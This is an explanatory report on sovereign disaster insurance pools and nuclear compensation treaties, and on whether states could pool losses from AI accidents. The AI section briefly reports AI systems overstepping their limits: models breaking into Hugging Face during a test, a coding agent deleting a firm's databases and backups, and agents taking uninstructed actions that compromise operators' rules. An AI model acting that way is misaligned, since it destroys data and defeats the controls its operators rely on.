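Martinez-Diaz and colleagues report that ARC's three steadiest buyers tended to receive less aid per person after disasters than other African countries. This is consistent with aid discouraging governments from buying insurance. But there are only three of these countries, all in West Africa, and they may have stayed for other reasons, such as support from senior officials. Some people e-Pact interviewed also complained that donors were funding ARC while offering its members emergency funds and credit lines that competed with its insurance.

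Some Pacific governments object that it is unfair for them to pay premiums, because the countries that emitted most of the greenhouse gases should bear much or all of the cost of climate disasters. Subsidizing the premiums partly answers this objection, but lowering them through better diversification does not.

### What a pool can demand of a sovereign government

A pool's conditions bind a sovereign government only because it has agreed to them. Turkey could make earthquake insurance compulsory for its citizens, but no higher authority can make governments join ARC or CCRIF, or stay in them. A pool can still refuse to insure a government or withhold money from it, as ARC can by withdrawing a certificate or paying into escrow.

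When a member leaves, the pool loses its premium and the remaining risks become less diverse. Members also help run the pool. At ARC Ltd., for example, insured governments and donors both sit on the committee that nominates board members. This dependence on members makes it difficult for an insurer to be strict with them, and ARC often was not.

Several governments signed ARC policies and then did not pay the premium. ARC Ltd. kept those policies in force and wrote off many of the debts. This was costly, and it created a risk that governments would wait to see whether the rains failed before deciding whether to pay. e-Pact warned in 2017 that flexible deadlines might discourage governments from paying on time.

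Of the three governments that signed for 2018–19, only The Gambia had paid by August 2019. Cancelling the policies of Burkina Faso and Senegal would have left ARC Ltd. with a pool of one country. ARC Ltd. later stated that governments must keep their payments current to remain members of the company. This rule should be easier to enforce in a larger pool and when donors pay part of the premium.

ARC Ltd. has also paid governments when their original policies did not require it to. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues count two such payouts by 2019, US$8.1 million to Malawi and US$2.4 million to Mauritania in 2018. ARC described the Malawi payment as a payout under an amended policy, but it had amended the policy after the drought. An insurer generally cannot recover such payments from its reinsurers, so it pays them from its own funds. The two payouts equaled more than half of the US$18 million fall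 in ARC Ltd.'s capital between 2016 and 2018. Both countries still left the pool, although both eventually bought more insurance or received later payouts.

Since 2017, CCRIF's cyclone and earthquake policies have covered near misses through a clause that provides a small payment if the modelled loss is at least half the attachment point but does not reach it. The payment cannot exceed the policy's annual premium. Six countries received one in the first season. Because the terms are set in advance, a government knows before a disaster what it can claim, and the insurer can include the cost in its price. If payouts were discretionary, the amount might depend on how strongly the government complained.

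ARC was firmer about its planning requirement. Even after rewriting Malawi's policy in the country's favour, ARC would not release the US$8.1 million until it had approved the government's plan for spending the money.

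## What happened when states pooled cover for epidemics and nuclear accidents?

The World Bank's pandemic insurance paid out once, for COVID-19, and 64 countries shared the money. The main worldwide fund for nuclear accidents has never had to pay. A state with nuclear installations can join that fund only if it also belongs to a separate treaty on nuclear safety. ARC and CCRIF have no entry condition concerned with prevention.

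### How the World Bank insured against pandemics

When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, governments and aid agencies struggled to raise money quickly enough to contain it. In 2016 the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) to help the world's poorest countries in the next large outbreak. Donors paid the premiums, so the countries covered paid nothing, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

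The PEF had a cash window and an insurance window. The cash window could send money within days once a steering body approved it. The insurance window offered up to US$425 million, but only if an outbreak met fixed conditions. The World Bank obtained this cover in July 2017 by selling catastrophe bonds to investors and agreeing swaps, contracts in which insurers take on a risk for a fee. It divided the bonds and swaps into two classes.

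| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds (US$ million) | 225 | 95 |
| Swaps (US$ million) | 50 | 55 |
| Total (US$ million) | 275 | 150 |
| Diseases | Pandemic influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola, Marburg, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |

For a coronavirus, class A required a more severe outbreak than class B and would pay only 16.67 percent of its total. The most that COVID-19 could bring was therefore:

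- US$150 million + (16.67% × US$275 million) = US$195.84 million

The insurance paid for COVID-19 only when all of these conditions held:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There had been at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the developing countries that the World Bank finances.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20 percent of the total.
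- Cases in the developing countries were growing exponentially.

Conditions like these separate a pandemic from a local outbreak, which keeps the insurance affordable, but they also delay payouts while a disease spreads. Late money after a hurricane prolongs people's suffering without making the hurricane worse, whereas late money in an epidemic may allow more people to catch the disease.

The fourth condition caused another difficulty because confirming a case usually takes a laboratory test. A shortage of laboratories could therefore delay the money a country needed for testing.

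### Ebola in Congo, then COVID-19

Before COVID-19, the PEF's cash window paid out for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with US$11.4 million for the first in 2018 and US$50 million for the second in 2019. At the government's request, the money went directly to the World Health Organization and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency.

The World Bank also began formally monitoring the second outbreak for a possible insurance payout. Class B covered Ebola, but the insurance paid nothing. If the Ebola conditions had a cross-border rule like the one for COVID-19, an epidemic that stayed almost entirely within Congo could not have triggered a payout, however many people it killed. Such a rule would deny a payout to a government that stopped a disease from crossing its borders.

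COVID-19 first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020. AIR Worldwide needed two weeks of data to confirm this and published its report in mid-April, nearly four months after doctors had identified the outbreak. On 27 April the steering body divided the US$195.84 million among 64 countries according to their population and reported cases, with extra weight for fragile and conflict-affected states. Each country received between US$1 million and US$15 million. The last payments went out by 30 September.

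The World Bank defends the insurance on the grounds that it paid early in the poorest countries' own epidemics. When COVID-19 met the conditions for a payout, these countries had reported 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the world total. By 24 April, three days before the steering body allocated the money, the number had risen to 35,195, according to Artemis. Both figures count only reported cases, so they are a poor measure of how far the disease had spread in countries that could test few people.

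Critics objected to the cost as well as the delay. By the end of February 2020, investors had received almost US$100 million in interest, while the poorest countries had received nothing for COVID-19, according to *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020), an article by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group described the PEF's funding as "small and not rapid" in *The World Bank's Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*.

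The criticism of the cost is the weaker of the two. Interest on a catastrophe bond normally includes an ordinary return on the money investors have put up, so not all of the US$100 million was a charge for pandemic risk. Donors paid US$107.2 million in premiums for three years of cover, or about 8.4 cents a year per dollar of cover. In 2024/25, CCRIF's Caribbean members paid less per dollar of cover for cyclones and earthquakes, and more for rainfall. The payout was almost twice the premiums, but the bonds and swaps matured on 15 July 2020, so a pandemic that began six months later would have triggered no payout.

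The evaluators' complaint that the grants were too small is harder to answer. The average grant was about US$3 million per country, while the World Bank Group had promised up to US$160 billion for its whole response to COVID-19.

The grants were small partly because every country needed help at once. Pooling saves money when members rarely claim in the same year, but one virus can strike them all. The recipients bore the shortage, because US$195.84 million, which would have been a substantial sum for two or three countries, was split among 64. The PEF itself could not run out of money as an ordinary insurer might, because its bond investors had paid in advance and its payouts had a fixed limit.

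The PEF gave governments no reason to prepare, either. A poor country qualified when it had an outbreak, and it could not spend the money on preparedness. A neighbouring country with no cases yet could receive nothing, even if it urgently needed to train nurses and equip its border clinics.

The World Bank did not renew the insurance and closed the PEF in April 2021. The Devex opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued that the Bank should have improved the facility instead of closing it, since early money is valuable in any outbreak. The argument has some force, because the cash window, a simpler arrangement, had provided money in Congo for outbreaks that the insurance did not cover.

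### ARC tries to pay earlier

ARC launched epidemic insurance in December 2022. African finance ministers had asked for it after the West African Ebola crisis, according to three ARC staff members, Kavuma, Bah and Agyarko (2022), in *Epidemic Preparedness And Response*. Artemis' *Parametric outbreak & epidemic insurance launched by ARC* reported that the insurance is meant to pay soon after health officials detect an outbreak, while there is still a chance to contain it.

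Senegal was the first buyer of epidemic insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC). Its policy provided up to US$5 million, according to ARC's chief executive, Ndlovu, in *Building resilient healthcare systems in Africa with a focus on outbreaks*. He said ARC had selected Ebola, Marburg, Lassa fever and meningitis for the product, but ARC left out Lassa fever when it announced Senegal's cover. The German company Munich Re led the policy's reinsurers, according to Artemis' *ARC launches parametric epidemic cover with Munich Re as lead reinsurer*.

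It is unclear whether Senegal needed a separate plan for epidemics. ARC requires an approved Operations Plan, but Senegal's plan at the time dealt only with drought. A drought plan's lists of villages that need rice would not help officials isolate Ebola patients or trace their contacts. ARC did arrange for expert help in 2021, when it signed an agreement with a research institute in Senegal's capital to help African governments prepare for outbreaks and plan their responses (ReliefWeb, *The African Risk Capacity (ARC) Group and the Fondation Institut Pasteur*, 2021).

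It is also unclear whether Senegal has renewed its policy or whether any other government has bought one. The product therefore provides little evidence about whether insurance can lead governments to prepare for epidemics.

Its design has one clear advantage over the PEF's, because money that helps contain an outbreak can reduce the total loss, including in neighbouring countries that have bought no insurance. The payout also gives a government some reason to report an outbreak promptly. But a report can frighten away tourists and trading partners, and US$5 million may not be enough to outweigh that.

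Paying for detected outbreaks could also penalise good preparation. A government with better laboratories will find outbreaks that another would miss, so it may receive more payouts. Under risk-based pricing, its premium would rise, even though early detection makes the region safer.

### Two layers of money for a nuclear accident

Unlike a drought, a nuclear accident happens at a plant with an operator, and governments can make that operator pay first. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, a 1997 treaty, adds money from other states if the first payment doesn't cover the damage.

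The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998) requires the country where an accident happens to guarantee a first layer of compensation of at least 300 million special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies. The operator is liable even if it was not at fault, and it normally provides the first layer through insurance or another form of security. The state makes up any shortfall. In India, the operator of a large reactor must cover 15 billion rupees, and the government covers the rest of the SDR 300 million.

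The second layer, which comes from all the member states, was worth SDR 117.9 million in January 2026, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026). This is small by the standards of the richest nuclear states. Germany, which is not a member, requires nuclear power plant operators to have €2.5 billion in financial security.

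The second layer holds no money, although people call it a fund. Member states pay only after an accident, when claims exceed the first layer. Payouts don't depend on a parametric index, and victims claim compensation under the law of the country where the accident happened. The money should therefore match the damage more closely than a parametric payout would, but it will probably take longer to arrive.

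The treaty covers only installations used for peaceful purposes. If a member relies on the treaty's annex rather than an older liability convention, its operators are also not liable for accidents directly caused by armed conflict.

### What each state would owe

Each state's contribution depends on the power of its reactors and on its UN rate of assessment, the percentage of the UN's regular budget that it pays:

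- reactor part = SDR 300 × the state's reactor capacity in megawatts of thermal power
- UN part = 10% of all members' reactor parts × the state's share of the members' combined UN rates
- contribution = reactor part + UN part

Each state's contribution is also capped at a percentage of all members' contributions, calculated before any caps. That percentage is the state's UN rate plus 8 percentage points, and it rises once the members' total capacity reaches 625,000 megawatts. The cap does not apply to the state where the accident happened.

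All the numbers in this example are invented. The members have 400,000 megawatts of reactor capacity between them, and their UN rates add up to 40 percent. The contributions based on reactor capacity therefore total SDR 120 million. The members owe another 10 percent of that, or SDR 12 million, divided according to their UN rates, for a total of SDR 132 million. An accident happens in a third member state.

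| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor capacity (megawatts) | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| UN rate | 4% | 22% |
| Reactor part (SDR million) | 6.0 | 75.0 |
| UN part (SDR million) | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Contribution before the cap (SDR million) | 7.2 | 81.6 |
| Cap (SDR million) | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| Amount owed (SDR million) | 7.2 | 39.6 |

State A pays SDR 7.2 million. State B pays SDR 42 million less than the basic formula requires, and the treaty doesn't require the others to pay the difference. If no other state reaches its cap, victims have SDR 90 million instead of SDR 132 million. The cap is meant for the treaty's early years, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)*. Without it, one or two states with many reactors might have had to pay an excessive share.

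Britain would contribute about £6.6 million per accident to a fund of about £120 million. Its energy minister told Parliament that no state had ever called on the fund (Shanks, 2025, *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*). No one can therefore know how quickly governments would pay, or whether some would refuse.

Two separate accidents would require two sets of contributions, so the first would not use up the money for the second. But the treaty counts a series of events with the same origin as one incident. If an earthquake damaged reactors at several plants and a court decided that it was the common origin of the accidents, all the victims might have to share one fund.

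### Who has joined, and why

The treaty took effect in April 2015, almost 18 years after states adopted it, because it first needed at least five members with 400,000 megawatts of reactor capacity between them. Britain became the twelfth member on 1 January 2026. Before then, the treaty covered about 180 power reactors, or 43 percent of those in operation, according to the IAEA's *Fifth Meeting on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025).

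| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Members | Argentina, Benin, Britain, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, United Arab Emirates, United States |
| Signed but not members (June 2025) | Australia, Czech Republic, Indonesia, Italy, Lebanon, Lithuania, Mauritius, Peru, Philippines, Senegal, Ukraine |
| Neither (examples) | China, France, Germany, South Korea |

France and Germany need it less because they belong to a European arrangement with a joint fund of €300 million. Britain belongs to both. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists no international liability convention for China or South Korea.

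Most governments seem drawn to the convention for reasons other than its fund. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025), the British government emphasised confidence for investors, protection for suppliers and help for exports. Victims must claim from the operator, in the courts of the country where the accident happened, so companies that supply reactor parts are less likely to be sued.

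Poland has a similar reason to join. It plans to start building nuclear power plants in 2027 and has given the contract for the first to an American consortium. Membership would put Poland and the United States under the same liability rules, according to the European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026). Poland and Lithuania need the European Union's permission to join, and the proposal to grant it dates from July 2026.

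Some governments stayed out because they feared the cost. The Embassy of Ghana in Vienna's *Ghana signs amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* explains that only three African states have joined the convention, because others, especially those without reactors, are concerned about contributions. In January 2026 the members agreed to exempt all countries without reactors from contributing, but every member must ratify the change before it takes effect.

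The change costs the existing members almost nothing. Benin and Montenegro, the only two members without reactors, would have owed SDR 3,756 between them (about £4,000), according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026). Larger economies without reactors would have owed more. But it is difficult to persuade a parliament to accept even a small charge for accidents at other countries' power plants.

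### A safety treaty as the price of entry

A state that has a nuclear installation can join the compensation treaty only if it is already a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty from 1994. If it leaves the safety convention, it loses its membership of the compensation treaty on the same day. States without a nuclear installation are exempt. Whether a state with only a small research reactor must comply depends on how the safety convention defines a nuclear installation.

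This condition is much easier to apply than ARC's review of plans, because anyone can check whether a government has joined a treaty.

But the compensation treaty sets no minimum safety standard of its own, requires no inspections and has no penalty for breaking the safety convention's rules. A government that neglected its reactors could therefore remain a member as long as it stayed in the safety convention.

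A state's safety record doesn't affect its contribution either. The formula uses reactor capacity and UN rates, but not past accidents, failed inspections or the age of a plant. In the example, State A would owe SDR 7.2 million however safe its reactors were, and it would have to pay even if another member's carelessness had caused the accident. The treaty allows the accident state to pass a law to recover public money from an operator that was at fault, but an operator facing such large claims may have little left to recover.

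The treaty strengthens states' incentive to set aside money for victims by giving those that set aside more better access to the common fund. Normally, half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. With a fund of SDR 117.9 million, victims at home could receive at most about SDR 59 million. If the state has guaranteed at least SDR 600 million of its own money in advance, the whole fund is available to victims at home and abroad.

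There is no comparable evidence that the entry condition has made reactors safer. The best evidence would be that a government joined the safety convention, or improved its safety rules, in order to enter the compensation treaty. The reasons Britain and Poland have given concern investors, suppliers and lawsuits. If the condition has influenced any government, the legal protection probably mattered more than a share of SDR 117.9 million.

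## Could losses from AI be pooled and priced among states?

A pool of states could probably provide some emergency cash after an AI accident that hit one or a few of its members. It could not compensate the world for a catastrophe that hit most members at once. There is too little loss data to price either kind of cover with confidence. There appears to be no published design for a pool in which governments insure one another against AI accidents, and existing proposals mostly concern AI companies.

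### What insurers will cover

A pool would need reinsurance, so the commercial market is a good guide to what the pool could offer. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI and so covered many AI losses by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced forms that let them exclude generative AI. One excludes injuries, property damage and advertising claims linked to generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

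More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and state regulators have reportedly approved over 80 percent of such requests. The Washington think tank CSIS gives these figures in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, secured the option but said it had no current plans to apply it.

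Other insurers sell AI cover with low limits. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to US$50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The policy resembles parametric insurance because it pays if the insured AI system misses a target, such as an accuracy rate, agreed between Munich Re and the customer. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to cover small American businesses for a defined "AI Incident". The definition includes cases where an AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision, exceeds its authority, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

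The largest developers cannot buy nearly as much cover as they want. OpenAI reportedly had up to US$300 million of cover in 2025. Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers seem able to price a single system they have tested, but a pool of states would have to price a whole country's exposure to systems that its government may not own or even know about.

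### Proposals for catastrophe finance

Most proposals would make developers pay for extreme losses, with governments or investors as financial backers. Trout (2024) proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that a government cover developers' liabilities in return for a compulsory fee. Because there is no record of such losses, the government would set the fee by surveying experts. To encourage honesty, it would score their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

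Other proposals share the cost among developers. An article in Lawfare suggests that if one company caused more damage than it could pay for, the rest of the industry should cover the excess, with riskier companies paying more. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) favours a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, that would also enforce safety standards. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that a mutual might be combined with catastrophe bonds and government backstops. According to CSIS, they outline about US$500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. CSIS wants the US Congress to prepare a layer of federal cover above the industry's money, but warns against authorising it before there is enough loss data.

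*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) comes closest to proposing a pool of states. Tran considers international compensation funds and risk-pooling for cross-border harm, but deliberately does not design an institution, and doubts that rivals such as the United States and China would agree on one.

The most detailed prices are for catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) assumes that a bond for an AI developer would lose an average of 2 percent of its value a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want an extra return of four to six times that amount:

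- annual cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

A government buying US$100 million of cover at this price would pay US$10–14 million a year and receive an average of US$2 million a year. The premium would be five to seven times the annual expected loss, compared with about 1.3 times for ARC in 2021. The 2 percent expected loss is a guess, but most of the premium is the extra return that investors would demand for uncertainty. They would also worry that an AI disaster would reduce the value of their technology shares, whereas a hurricane usually has little effect on the stock market.

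### Four possible triggers

A pool would also have to define the event that triggers a payout. Four options have different weaknesses:

| Trigger | Speed | Objectivity | Basis risk | Attribution to AI | Ease of manipulation by the insured state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured service outage | Hours or days | High, with outside monitoring | High, because many harms cause no outage | Needs a separate investigation | Low, though officials could delay repairs |
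| Estimated economic loss | Weeks or months | Depends on the model and data | Low if the model is good | Needs a separate investigation | Moderate, because the state supplies much of the data |
| Expert severity rating | Probably weeks | Moderate | Moderate | Experts can assess it | Moderate, because the state controls much of the evidence |
| Declared emergency | Hours or days | Low | High, because politics affects declarations | Depends on the government's account | High |

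Among the harms AI could cause, an outage is the easiest to turn into a payout formula. A hypothetical policy might pay a country US$2 million for each hour beyond the twelfth in which most of its card payments fail, up to US$50 million. The country would receive US$16 million for a 20-hour failure. But the policy would also pay if a power cut caused the outage with no AI involved, and it would pay nothing if an AI agent stole every patient's hospital records without interrupting any service.

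Finding the cause can take longer than measuring the damage. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken in during a test. A small country's interior ministry would have fewer specialists than Hugging Face, and a developer facing a large claim might be slower to admit responsibility.

A dispute over the cause of a loss could delay a payout for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled the dispute, worth about US$1.4 billion, in January 2024.

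An estimate of economic loss would match a government's needs more closely, as CCRIF's modelled loss is meant to do. But CCRIF starts with storm data from outside bodies, while an AI pool might have to rely on the insured government's own figures for lost tax revenue or closed offices.

An expert panel could assess the cause and the damage together. It would need published criteria, access to computer records, and protection for its members from political pressure. Even then, if a rating of four paid US$20 million and a rating of three paid nothing, a government near the boundary would have a strong incentive to dispute the rating.

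Using an emergency declaration to trigger payouts would be quick, but the government making the declaration would also receive the money. The US terrorism insurance programme avoids this conflict because the Treasury secretary, who certifies an attack, is part of the government that would have to pay. Governments may also declare too few emergencies. ARC found that some avoided declaring a drought because doing so was politically embarrassing.

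A pool could combine triggers. AI Frontiers suggests putting money in escrow as soon as a measured event occurs and releasing it after a court confirms liability, but a government that needs cash within days cannot wait for a court ruling. A pool might instead pay a small advance after an outage and let experts decide on the rest. Some advances would then go to governments whose outages had nothing to do with AI.

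The pool could also cover serious digital outages whatever their cause. This would avoid disputes over whether AI caused an outage, and would add risks that are less closely related to each other. But the price would be a poor measure of a country's AI risk, and the policy would still not cover AI accidents that cause no outage.

### What a risk rating would need

To charge each state according to its risk, a pool would need loss data, a model that turns the data into expected payouts, and evidence that government measures reduce losses. All three are largely missing for AI insurance.

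AI incident databases help insurers imagine scenarios by showing the range of things that go wrong, but they are much less useful for estimating how often a country will suffer a costly accident. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen examined four databases of incidents and lawsuits, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Reported cases grew by 29.7 to 62.2 percent a year, depending on the database. Eling warned against treating this as growth in insurable losses, because wider use of AI, more reporting and changes in what the databases cover also increase the count.

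The incidents are also mostly the wrong kind for a state pool. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominated incidents and that lawsuits concentrated on intellectual property. A finance ministry can't use either to estimate how often an AI failure will stop electricity or pension payments, or what the failure will cost. Calculating a frequency also requires data on how many systems were in use without an accident. Trout and colleagues try to address this by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage.

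AI data also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. If that continued for two years, task length would increase 64-fold, and losses from the start of the period would be of little use for predicting losses from systems at the end. Decades of rainfall records are still useful for estimating drought risk, even though that risk changes too.

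Better incident reporting would help. CSIS recommends a confidential national database, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses, with compulsory reports for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In November 2026 officials on President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

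A model for AI losses would need to estimate how often a system fails, which services depend on it and how much a failure costs. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the risk-modelling company CyberCube, proposes a framework with six families of events. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use performance tests in place of missing loss records. Tests can show how often a system makes mistakes under test conditions, but a pool would also need to know whether, for example, a hospital could keep working without the system. Insurers often don't know which AI models their customers use, and a government may not know which ones its hospitals and power companies use.

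Incident data collected by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, offer some evidence on precautions for individual AI systems. The rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. Oversight may have prevented injuries, but the two groups of systems may also do different work, and a driverless car can injure someone more easily than office software can. Other categories in the data are too broad to help set prices. Accountability problems, for example, appeared in 95.5 percent of the incidents, so they barely distinguish one system from another.

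A pool would need similar evidence for countries, such as data on whether those with manual backups for essential services lose less when an AI system fails. Without that evidence, a rating would reward governments for completing a checklist that might not reduce losses. Cyber insurers had this problem for two decades. In research cited by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that these insurers enforced their security requirements inconsistently and competed mainly on price and breadth of cover.

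### Why adding members might not help

Even perfect data would not make AI losses in different countries independent. Suppose *n* states have equal risks, and each state's annual loss has a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how far losses typically differ from their average. The correlation between any two states' losses is ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together.

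The variance, or squared standard deviation, of the average loss combines *n* individual variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of ρσ², all divided by *n*². Simplifying and taking the square root gives:

- standard deviation of the average loss = σ√((1 − ρ)/*n* + ρ)

Adding members shrinks the first part of the expression but leaves the second part, ρ, unchanged.

| Number of states | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
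|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 5 | 0.45σ | 0.77σ | 0.96σ |
| 20 | 0.22σ | 0.72σ | 0.95σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.71σ | 0.95σ |

If σ is US$50 million, pooling 20 states with uncorrelated losses reduces it to about US$11 million per state. If the losses have a correlation of 0.9, pooling reduces it only to about US$48 million, and adding 80 more states makes almost no difference.

Even a small correlation can matter for rare disasters. In the earlier example of two countries with independent droughts, a reserve of US$10 million was enough. A correlation of 0.04 would raise the chance of a double claim from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 227. That is above the 1-in-250 limit, so the pool would need US$20 million. A larger pool would not usually be so close to the limit, but it would also need more capital if its members' losses were correlated.

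Nobody knows how strongly AI losses would be correlated among states. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80 percent of deployments. If that is roughly true in most countries, a pool with members on every continent would still depend on the same three companies. CSIS compares a group of policyholders that share a model to "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones". A defect in one widely used model could disrupt hospitals in Kenya, banks in Jamaica and tax offices in Fiji on the same day.

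Some AI accidents would be local and need not affect others who use the same model. In April 2026, for example, an AI coding agent deleted a software company's databases and backups using an access token with too many permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Losses from such local mistakes would be less correlated than losses from defects in a shared model, so a pool could diversify them much more easily.

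Some insurers already exclude AI failures that hit many customers at once. A pool could do the same, but its members would then have no cover in the worst emergencies. Or it could limit its total payout for any one event. Suppose 20 states each have US$25 million of cover and the pool will pay at most US$100 million per event. A state claiming alone would receive its full US$25 million, but if all 20 claimed, each would get US$5 million. The World Bank's pandemic grants were small partly because many countries shared a limited payout.

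### Emergency cash and worldwide compensation

A pool might work well for a contained accident. If an AI agent corrupted one country's pension records, a US$25 million payout could help pay for staff to process claims by hand, engineers to restore the records and temporary payments to pensioners. The pool would not have to cover the full loss. CCRIF paid only about 1 percent of Jamaica's damage after Hurricane Melissa.

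A worldwide AI catastrophe would be far too large for a pool of states to cover. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario with about US$100 billion in direct damage, which could cost several trillion dollars in lost GDP if it caused an economic slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. AI Frontiers estimates that five major developers could initially support US$350–500 million of catastrophe bonds. US$500 million would pay for 0.5 percent of the direct damage. States would struggle to add money afterwards because their tax revenue would be falling.

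Tran argues that public compensation schemes could leave AI companies with the profits while the public bears the losses. A pool could pay a government quickly and then seek repayment from the developer, but contracts may limit how much it can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If those terms applied to a ministry that had paid OpenAI US$2 million in that period, the ministry could recover no more than US$2 million for an accident that cost US$25 million.

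Supporters of a pool could reasonably argue that it doesn't need to solve these problems before it starts. Cyber insurers began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and low limits, years before they had good data. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect AI insurance to develop the same way and think worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. A pool could begin with small, capped payouts for local accidents, drawn from reserves that donors provide. Poorer governments would gain most, since they have the least cash and may find it hard to borrow during an emergency.

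Opponents could reply that governments can prepare for the same accidents with a reserve fund, which needs no trigger and can pay for any emergency. At AI Frontiers' lowest price, US$100 million of cover would cost US$10 million a year. A government that saved this amount instead would have US$100 million after ten years, even without interest. If the 2 percent expected loss means a 2 percent chance of a full payout each year, the chance of an accident during those ten years would be only about 18 percent.

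At that price, the reserve fund looks better for a government that can leave the money untouched. Insurance would be much more attractive if better data and a low correlation reduced the premium. At ARC's 2021 ratio of 1.3 times the expected payout, the same cover would cost US$2.6 million a year, and a government saving that amount would need more than 38 years to accumulate US$100 million.

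## Would states prepare for AI accidents in order to be insured?

Some states probably would, if donors paid enough of the premium. These would mostly be poorer states that might suffer AI accidents but have no large AI developers. The United States and China have large AI developers, but they can pay for their own emergencies, so insurance would give them little reason to prepare differently.

### A specimen plan for AI accidents

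A plan for AI accidents would have to cover more than ARC's drought plans do, because officials would also need to discover the accident and stop it from spreading. The plan below is for an imaginary country with US$30 million of cover. The last column gives ways to check each promise without reading secret documents.

| Part of the plan | What the government promises | How an outsider could check |
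|---|---|---|
| Detection and reporting | Ministries, hospitals, banks and utilities report suspected AI accidents and near misses within 24 hours to an office with staff on duty day and night | Send a test report on a Saturday night and time the reply |
| Responsible authority | A named official leads the response and tells the head of government within 24 hours of confirming an accident | Read the official's appointment and telephone the duty number |
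| Powers to isolate systems | The authority can disconnect systems and cancel an AI agent's passwords for up to 14 days, after which parliament must agree | Read the law and time a drill |
| Continuity of essential services | Hospitals, pensions, payments and electricity can run for three days without AI | Watch staff work without the system for a day |
| Contact with developers and other states | The main AI suppliers agree in writing to report accidents within 24 hours, and officials keep a list of their counterparts abroad | Read the agreements and call some of the contacts |
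| Exercises | Two a year, one of them unannounced | Attend one and read the report on it |
| Use of a payout | Budgets for payouts of US$5 million, US$15 million and US$30 million, with first payments within 14 days | Ask the finance ministry to rehearse the transfer |

The last check reflects ARC's experience in Niger and Senegal, where the treasuries were slow to pass on the money.

The plan also needs a definition of an accident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three American agencies defined one kind, a "control incident", in October 2026. The term refers to significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. The definition excludes damage done by an agent that an attacker has tricked, because the agencies treat that agent as instructed. A hospital needs its records back in either case, so the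 plan should apply to both, even if the insurance pays for only one.

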